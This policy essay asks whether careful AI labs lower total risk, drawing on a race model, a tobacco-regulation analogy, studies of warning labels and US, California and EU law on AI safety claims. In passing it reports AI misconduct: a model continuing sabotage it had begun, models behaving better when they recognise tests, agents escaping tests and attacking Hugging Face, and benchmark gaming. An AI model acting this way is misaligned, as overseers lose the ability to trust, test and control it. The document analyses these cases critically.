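Anthropic is probably somewhat more careful than most of its rivals, but that is a relative claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, responded to Coxon's resignation by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His figure is a personal estimate of the risk from AI in general, so it doesn't measure how much of that risk comes from Anthropic.

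It also matters whether the more careful company replaces its rival or operates alongside it, as Anthropic does with OpenAI. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 10%. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk halves. If both operate and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

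### When an extra competitor raises the risk

That sum assumes that the careless company behaves the same whether or not it has a new rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors change their behaviour.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

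Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a similar team. But if it does win, which happens 1/n of the time, it is ε more likely to cause a disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

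If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

When µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams both choose s = 1, and the risk of disaster is zero. With a third team, each chooses s = 2/3, and the risk rises to 33%. The teams are no more reckless by nature, but each now wins less often and so loses less by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams are alike, which leaves out the case that matters most here, in which one team is more careful than the others. The last column below extends their model to include a third team that always takes full precautions, while the other two respond in their own interest.

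| Risk of disaster, with µ = 1 | Two teams | Third team like the others | Third team that never cuts safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | about 12% |
| Maximum enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | about 50% |

With moderate enmity, the careful team never causes a disaster, but total risk rises because the other two teams reduce their safety to about 0.85. With maximum enmity, the other two reduce their safety so much that the careful team wins only about 4% of the time and makes almost no difference.

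To lower the risk by much, the careful team would have to win often without cutting safety, so it would need to be more capable than the others. This is a problem for the argument, because a careful company has little effect on who wins unless it gets ahead, and to get ahead it has to push the technology forward.

An extra competitor sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams skimp on safety. When capability also counts for much more than risk-taking, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, adding a third ordinary team lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 3.1%.

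The model has one race and one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real companies release many AI systems, and companies that are behind can cause accidents too. The 12% and 33% figures are therefore not forecasts, but the model shows that a company's own good conduct can't establish that its entry lowered total risk.

### Did earlier entrants speed up the race?

Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to speed up AI before they started the company. In 2019 they worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add computing power and data, and they then led the training of GPT-3. They did much of this work at OpenAI, which had also promised to be careful.

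Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally kept its capabilities research unpublished, so as not to help AI become more powerful any faster. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that the company's leaders went further in private, giving early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. The company allegedly then released models that it described as advancing the frontier. It is hard to verify what impression the leaders gave.

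Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is good evidence of restraint, but it didn't stop the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic entered the market a few months later. This supports the premise that others would have gone ahead anyway. It also suggests that one careful company can do little to slow the race by waiting.

Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that the company's 2023 statement discusses neither its own incentives to accelerate nor how its actions would affect other labs. This is slightly unfair, because the statement does mention the danger of accelerating competitive races. But it offers no way to tell whether Anthropic is making the race worse, and nobody seems to have produced one since. Still, the entry of a well-funded competitor at the frontier has more likely sped up AI development than slowed it.

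### Did they spread safer practices?

Safety frameworks are the strongest evidence of Anthropic's influence, since its main rivals adopted them after it did. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. The clauses that allow weaker safeguards may have spread from Anthropic to OpenAI in the same way.

A more recent example came with Amodei's essay, published on September 12, 2026. Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. The essay proposes three steps:

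1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar oversight, and that both he and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei. Altman's quick promise is the kind of influence the argument predicts, but inspectors alone don't slow anything down. The slowdown depends on the other two steps, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

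Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布*, reports that in November OpenAI's Pachocki published some of the company's internal training measurements and suggested that the industry track progress by perplexity, which falls as an AI model gets better at predicting text. In the race model, sharing such information is dangerous because teams that know how close their rivals are have more reason to cut corners. But the race model gives teams no way to make a deal. Companies that wanted to agree on a limit to the speed of development would need some measure of this kind to enforce it.

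Governments have been harder to persuade. In June, Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous AI. His proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After the September essay, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen".

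### Staying or leaving

Employees face a smaller version of the same argument. If a safety-minded researcher leaves, the company may hire somebody who cares less.

Coxon rejected that reasoning on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his OpenAI shares.

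A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the case more generally in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he rejects each company's claim that it must be first because only it will use the technology morally. In his view, none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and their safety teams are not slowing the race enough.

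The effect of a resignation depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so his departure did not reduce Anthropic's safety work. If most alignment researchers followed Bengio's advice, the companies might move just as fast with fewer people looking for problems. Benton took a middle course by moving from Anthropic's safety team to METR, the kind of outside evaluator that Amodei wants inside every company.

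Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. It has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany. LawZero is also an attempt by careful people to build advanced AI. Having no shareholders removes one source of pressure, but LawZero would still need to show that its research didn't speed up other developers.

By late November, the doubts had spread well beyond those who had resigned. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are among the companies' thousands of staff.

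OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This warning is correct and weakens the case for building first, because a careful company that never releases its most dangerous model can still lose control of it.

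Some people give up shares so that they can make these warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the view, held by some members of the public according to Liu, that all the warnings are marketing.

### Tobacco companies as leaders of harm reduction

Philip Morris International has said since 2016 that it wants to replace cigarettes with products such as IQOS, a goal it calls a "smoke-free future", but it still sells Marlboro outside the United States. Its argument, which resembles that of the AI companies, is that smokers will buy nicotine from somebody, so it is better if the seller also offers them something less harmful and invests in improving it. Companies in both industries profit from products whose dangers they say they are reducing.

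Both have also faced the charge of seeking rules that suit them. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict laws to lock in its dominance. Philip Morris USA, the American market leader, supported the 2009 Tobacco Control Act while some rivals opposed it. A company can back a good rule for selfish reasons, so the charge is weak evidence about whether the rule is good.

The comparison with tobacco fails in several places, and some of the differences do not favour the AI companies. Philip Morris has a separate product with measured reductions in toxic exposure, and a smoker who switches to it completely stops inhaling cigarette smoke. Anthropic has no such separate product, since Claude is both the careful alternative and a source of the danger.

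Philip Morris could therefore stop selling cigarettes and keep selling the safer products. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to keep selling its current models and stop training more capable ones, but it would then lose the place at the frontier that its argument depends on.

The excuse that somebody else would sell the product also fits cigarettes better than AI. If Philip Morris withdrew Marlboro, many of its customers would switch brands and face the same risk. But a company that left an AI race might give the remaining companies less reason to cut corners on safety.

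Candour is the clearest difference in the AI companies' favour. Cigarette makers publicly denied for decades that their product caused disease, whereas Hubinger said openly, while still working at Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone. Governments therefore have a warning from inside the AI industry, which they never had from cigarette makers about light cigarettes.

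## AI safety claims under the modified-risk test

Section 911 covers only tobacco, so an AI company can call its product safer than another without asking a regulator first. The requirements of the tobacco rule still translate into five questions that anyone can ask about an AI safety claim:

1. Is it accurate against a comparator that it names?
2. Does it hold when people actually use the product, and not only in tests?
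3. What happens to total harm, counting existing users, people who would otherwise have used nothing or something safer, and third parties?
4. Do readers understand that "safer" does not mean "safe"?
5. Does the claim expire, and does anyone monitor its effects?

The table applies these questions to the five AI arguments. Waymo and Tesla made the same kind of claim but have separate rows because their evidence is so different.

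| Claim | Accurate against a named comparator? | Holds in actual use? | Effect on total harm | Do readers understand its limits? | Time limit and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is Anthropic's best-aligned model | Probably, against earlier Claude models | Partly; the worst behaviour appeared in long sessions that tests missed | Risk rose, by Anthropic's own account | Probably, since the same document calls it the riskiest model | No expiry; regular risk reports and some outside review |
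| ChatGPT gives 65% to 80% fewer poor answers to users in distress | Probably, against August's GPT-5 | Probably, but less reliably in long conversations | Probably fewer poor answers; effect on human help unknown | Doubtful, since OpenAI gave no failure rate | No expiry; mostly OpenAI's own tests |
| Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes | Yes, against human drivers in the same areas | Yes, on surface streets | Probably lower; nobody has measured which trips it replaces | Untested | Regular updates and compulsory crash reports |
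| Tesla's software is up to ten times safer | No, because it mixes two definitions of a crash | Some benefit is plausible | Unknown; depends on drivers' attention and extra travel | Doubtful; California found the product names misleading | No expiry; compulsory crash reports |
| A rival's weak safeguards justify weaker ones | Hard to verify for closed models | No company has publicly relied on it | Could rise sharply, especially from accidents | Better where the company must announce the change | Varies by company |
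| A careful developer should build first | Plausible, against less careful rivals | Nobody can observe the race without that developer | Uncertain; its entry probably sped up the race | Partly, since staff speak openly about the danger | None |

### The hardest judgments

Waymo's claim comes closest to passing. It is based on injury counts, so it resembles the disease claims that need a risk order. It lacks evidence of how riders would otherwise have travelled, but Waymo reduces injury crashes if at least 36% of its passenger miles replace human driving, even counting the miles its cars drive empty. I would accept the claim if it were limited to injury crashes on surface streets in the areas where Waymo has enough mileage.

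OpenAI's claim about ChatGPT is closer to an exposure claim. Fewer poor answers should mean less harm, but OpenAI counted answers, not suicides or psychotic episodes. An exposure order would suit such a claim, and the FDA could require the company to print the size of the reduction beside it. For ChatGPT, that disclosure should give the failure rate before and after the update.

An exposure order also allows only minimal increases in other harmful substances. The AI equivalent would be checking that no other kind of failure has become more common. Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview has one exception of this kind, because the model was more likely than its predecessors to continue sabotage it had apparently already begun.

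Whether Anthropic's claim passes the population standard depends on the baseline. Total risk was higher than it would have been without Mythos Preview, but calling the model "best-aligned" probably added little to it, because Anthropic restricted outside access and published a warning with the claim. Staff gave the model more freedom because they had seen it work reliably, not because they had read its system card. In the earlier nicotine example, by contrast, the product reduced harm and its advertisement slightly increased it.

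Unlike advertisements, the safety-framework clauses mainly have to convince the executive who decides whether to weaken a safeguard. Their argument is most likely to pass the modified-risk test when the risk is deliberate misuse and anyone can download and test the rival model. It fails for accidents, because preventing an accident in one company's product doesn't cause one in a rival's.

The argument for building first can't pass the modified-risk test, because section 911 puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim and nobody can produce the evidence. The argument could still be correct, and a government deciding whether to slow the whole industry has to act on its best guess about that. But a company should not present that guess as a demonstrated safety benefit.

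### Benchmark scores and smoking-machine readings

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers score AI models. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) explains that benchmarks let researchers compare many models under the same conditions, but society is much less standardised, so a model that does well in the laboratory can behave unexpectedly after release. Smoking machines likewise let researchers compare cigarettes under the same conditions, but their measurements could differ from what smokers inhaled.

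Companies can also design products to score well on either test, as cigarette makers did with filter vents. An AI developer can train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, or submit a version that customers never get. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have done the latter by quietly submitting a specially tuned model.

Scores can overstate an improvement even if nobody games them. For users with signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI's automated tests showed a much larger improvement than its estimate from real conversations did.

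Unlike a cigarette in a smoking machine, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, the test will make it look safer than it is, even if the tasks perfectly copy real ones.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker when it comes to user behavior. Smokers undid the benefit of light cigarettes because they wanted the nicotine. Hardly anyone wants a coding agent to delete their files, so most users have no reason to undo a safety improvement. The exceptions are people who try to get around safeguards and perhaps those who prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

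AI companies can also observe their products in use far more easily than cigarette companies could. A company that runs a model on its own servers can estimate failure rates from real conversations, as OpenAI did, so it has little excuse for supporting a safety claim with benchmark scores alone.

### Do labels and warnings change how people use AI?

A safety claim can raise total harm only if people respond to it. Most of the relevant experiments on AI have tested warnings, labels or information about reliability, and they have generally found small or mixed effects.

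In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants spent eight turns discussing a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees with the user. Some saw no label, some saw a basic notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw an explicit warning about either the chatbot's sycophancy or its possible impact on them.

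The basic notice had no significant effect on any of the perceptions measured. The explicit warnings lowered trust slightly:

| Effect compared with no label, in standard deviations | Sycophancy warning | Impact warning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |

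An effect of 0.18 standard deviations is small. If we picked one person who had seen the warning and one who had not, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Participants who saw the warnings felt just as understood by the chatbot, and the warnings did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A company that only surveyed trust could therefore conclude that a warning had worked when people were still following the advice.

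Warnings might even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers with comparisons to finance and medicine, suggests that people may stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, or take it as a sign of honesty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

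More specific information seems to have larger effects, though not always useful ones. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared two experiments, one of which helped participants judge whether an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Average trust in an overconfident AI's accuracy was 5.2 without this help and 4.4 with it. Trust in an AI with accurate confidence barely differed, at 5.2 and 5.0. But trust in an underconfident AI was also lower with help, at 4.4 compared with 5.0, even though such an AI is right more often than its stated confidence implies. Each comparison involved only about 80 people, and the groups with and without help came from separate experiments.

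Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. When the model explained its answers, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. When it gave sources, or when its explanations contradicted themselves, people relied less on its wrong answers. This suggests that people benefit more from information they can check than from an explanation that merely sounds convincing. A safety claim that gives a failure rate and links to the data might help in the same way, but the experiment tested individual answers, not claims about a product.

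Studies of certificates, which resemble safety claims more closely, have had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) summarises two studies in which labels had no effect on trust and a study of online shops in which a seal of assurance increased it. Another study proposed that labels increase trust in a system that people do not yet trust much, but add nothing once trust is high. If so, a safety claim might attract more users to an unfamiliar product than to ChatGPT.

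None of these experiments tested a claim that one AI product is safer than another, and such tests seem to be rare. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compares two favourable labels for AI in cars, but neither label compares the AI with an alternative. The closest evidence is still the ZYN study, in which a comparative claim barely changed smokers' beliefs and did not change their intentions. I expect a single sentence about an AI product to have a similarly small effect. Using a product every day and rarely seeing it fail probably does more to make people careless.

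An AI company could test whether its safety claim makes users less careful. It could show the claim to a random half of a group of users, plant harmless errors in the product's work, and count how many errors each half caught. The test may need many users. If users normally catch 90% of errors, about 200 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. If they normally catch 99%, the same chance of detecting a fall to 98% would take about 2,300 people in each half. Either fall doubles the number of errors users miss, which would cancel the benefit of a product that makes half as many errors.

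### Where the tobacco comparison breaks down

In the tobacco formula, using nothing is the safest choice. To cover AI as well, let r_new be the risk from the new product and r_alt the risk from whatever a person would otherwise do. Each new user then changes total harm by r_new − r_alt. For somebody who has never used nicotine, r_alt is zero, so taking up a pouch adds harm. For somebody who would otherwise drive, r_alt is higher than the risk in a Waymo, so an accurate claim that attracts drivers reduces total harm.

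Nobody knows the average r_alt (the risk without the chatbot) for chatbot users in distress, so nobody can tell whether a safety claim that attracts more of them raises or lowers total harm.

AI also has benefits that a standard based only on harm would miss. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against prior approval, cites reading medical scans, discovering drugs and finding security flaws. A product that slightly raises total harm could still be worth having. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which is more sympathetic to regulation, also argues that regulators should weigh benefits against harms, but points out that they need clear evidence of the benefits. Drug companies have to show that a drug works, but most AI companies face no such requirement for their products.

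The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organisations that buy an AI system from the people they use it on. A hospital can save money with a system whose mistakes injure patients, and the developer Mythos 5 targeted gained nothing from the test. Benefits to customers therefore do less to justify AI risks that fall on outsiders.

AI models also change too quickly for the tobacco timetable. *An FDA for AI* puts the lifetime of many models at 10 to 15 months, while the FDA took more than three and a half years to issue the first IQOS order. If a regulator took that long to review a claim about an AI model, the model could be three or four generations old by the time the claim was approved. A regulator could instead approve a measurement method, let companies apply it to each release, and make every claim expire when the model or its safeguards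 change substantially.

No one has data on the most severe harms from AI comparable to the decades of data on snus and smoking. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true risk per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So if a hundred AI models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, the annual risk per model could still be as high as 3%, which would be intolerable. Companies can count less severe failures that might lead to a catastrophe, such as agents escaping from tests, but they then have to infer the risk of catastrophe from those failures.

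A general-purpose model can also fail in too many ways to list. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits a particular application better than the underlying model. Similarly, the FDA refused a broad claim about snus and "health" but later accepted one naming six diseases. A claim about how a model answers suicidal users is narrow enough to test, but "best-aligned" covers so many kinds of behaviour that even a large set of tests would leave many out.

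### Would prior approval suppress true claims?

*An FDA for AI* argues that a cautious regulator can cause deaths. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that the public blames regulators for harmful drugs but not for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented.

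That argument concerns approval of the product. A rule like section 911 would let a company release its model but not call it safer. It wouldn't delay medical or scientific use, but buyers might have more trouble finding the safest model. Companies would also have less reason to invest in safety if they couldn't advertise the result.

The test could also strengthen the incentive to make models safer. A company that can advertise any favourable test result has a reason to improve its score as cheaply as possible, as the makers of light cigarettes did. The AI Now Institute argues that drug companies came to understand their products better because they could not sell them without evidence. If AI companies had to measure failures in actual use before advertising a model as safer, they would have a reason to reduce the failures that users encounter.

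I find that reply persuasive for advertising, but much less so for technical documents. Section 911 covers almost any message that implies a lower risk, so an AI version could stop Anthropic from publishing a system card, including its warnings, until a regulator approved it. Outside researchers would then learn about problems later. An AI rule should at least exempt complete reports of test results and require any advertisement based on them to include the unfavourable results.

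The drug industry already has a similar division. According to Pink Sheet's *Playing It Safe*, the FDA keeps unproven suggestions of a safety advantage out of drug labels but is less strict about the word "safer" elsewhere.

Prior approval would also favour large companies, as *An FDA for AI* warns. The tobacco record supports this, since the application for General Snus needed some 120,000 pages of supporting documents. A regulator could reduce the burden by publishing standard tests, but a new company would still have less data from actual use than OpenAI.

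US courts might reject a modified-risk test for AI safety claims. *An FDA for AI* compares prior approval of AI models to a prior restraint on speech, which US constitutional law rarely permits. The appeals court upheld section 911, but that case concerned advertising for an addictive product, and the court could rely on Congress's findings about misleading tobacco claims. Congress has made no similar findings about AI.

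A less restrictive approach is to require a company to have evidence, but not permission, before it makes a claim. Regulators would act only if the evidence turned out to be missing or weak, and by then the claim would already be public. The AI Now Institute finds that even the FDA loses much of its power once a product is on the market. Punishing a false claim afterwards is probably good enough for a writing assistant. The case for checking the claim first is much stronger for a driver-assistance system, because a driver who believes it may stop watching the road.

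### US federal law

Section 5 of the FTC Act already requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, though the company does not need the Federal Trade Commission's prior approval. The Act also prohibits statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the law firm Benesch, the FTC put the true figure at 53%, little better than chance. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that Workado promoted the software for general use but had trained or adjusted the model mainly to classify academic writing. The FTC's final order forbids false or unsupported claims. As with tar readings, the problem was that customers used the product in conditions different from those the company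 had prepared it for.

In 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the commission cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews. It decided that the possibility of misuse did not make the product illegal. DiResta says the FTC has become less willing to restrict AI products but still pursues false claims about them, as in its case against Air AI, which led to a proposed $18 million judgment.

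In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy and took public comments until the end of the month. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they promise the best possible answer. Under the proposal, a wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive, but misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are can be. A company can correct a false expectation with a clear and prominent disclosure, but not with small print.

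The proposal is mainly about companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers. The FTC (2026) also uses it to argue that federal law overrides some state rules, such as Colorado's AI law. The part about error rates would still apply to safety claims. A company could be at legal risk if it advertised 65% fewer failures and implied that failures were now very rare when they were not.

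Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require weighing a claim's effect on the population as a whole. The FTC could act against Tesla's mismatched crash figures if they misled buyers, but an accurate claim would be legal even if it increased total harm.

### Texas and the meaning of an error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries across all its customers. If the rate applied to each summary, up to about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination.

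The Texas attorney general considered the figure "likely inaccurate" and settled with Pieces in September 2024. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) says that for five years Pieces must explain what any advertised metric or benchmark means and how the company calculated it. Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate its claims, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

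Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate was accurate. The settlement includes no finding on who was right. It binds only Pieces, and the attorney general can end it early.

Its disclosure terms would still improve most of the AI claims in the table. Unlike OpenAI, Pieces had published an absolute rate, but readers could learn little from it without knowing which errors the company counted as severe and how it had found them. OpenAI's broad category of poor answers has the same problem.

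### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to regulating AI safety claims. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers of the most advanced models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The largest developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

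These developers must publish a framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally. A company that weakened its framework because of a rival would therefore have to give a reason, and could break the law if that reason was misleading.

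The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of separate poor answers to people in distress would not meet this definition, nor would ordinary car crashes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state attorney general enforces the law, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

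One commenter on that article objects that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Critics of section 911 have the same concern, and it is fair when applied to interviews and blog posts. The compulsory reports limit the effect, because a large developer can't stay silent about its own assessments. The good-faith exemption also protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

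*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policies and reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to the paper, California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### EU consumer law

EU consumer law also relies mainly on enforcement after a claim appears. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, including its risks, by making false statements or leaving out important information. Courts and regulators can require a business to produce evidence for its factual claims.

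A separate 2006 directive covers advertising that identifies a competitor or its products. Any comparison in such advertising must be objective and use features that are relevant, verifiable and representative. This requirement resembles the FDA's power to require a representative comparison product. But Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its own earlier models does not identify a competitor, so only the general rules on misleading claims could apply.

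### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

At least ten US states had sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026. Florida sued first, in June, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14, mostly under their consumer protection laws. The eight states allege that OpenAI made people believe ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing while the chatbot gave dangerous advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

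OpenAI answered with another comparative claim. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it described its protections for young users as "industry-leading" and said that "many other AI products lack" them. It did not name those products or say how often its own protections fail. A week earlier, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had reported that some of OpenAI's protections did not work as intended.

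The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran dangerous experiments under strict control and constant supervision. It says that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, and that OpenAI later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

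An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards were misleading.

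The nuisance claim goes further than a law on advertising could, because if California wins on it, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models even if every statement the company made was true. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state wants the court to stop the risky activities and award money. The other states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

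These cases are at an early stage, but similar ones have been expensive. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. An AI company could face much larger penalties under ordinary consumer law than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.
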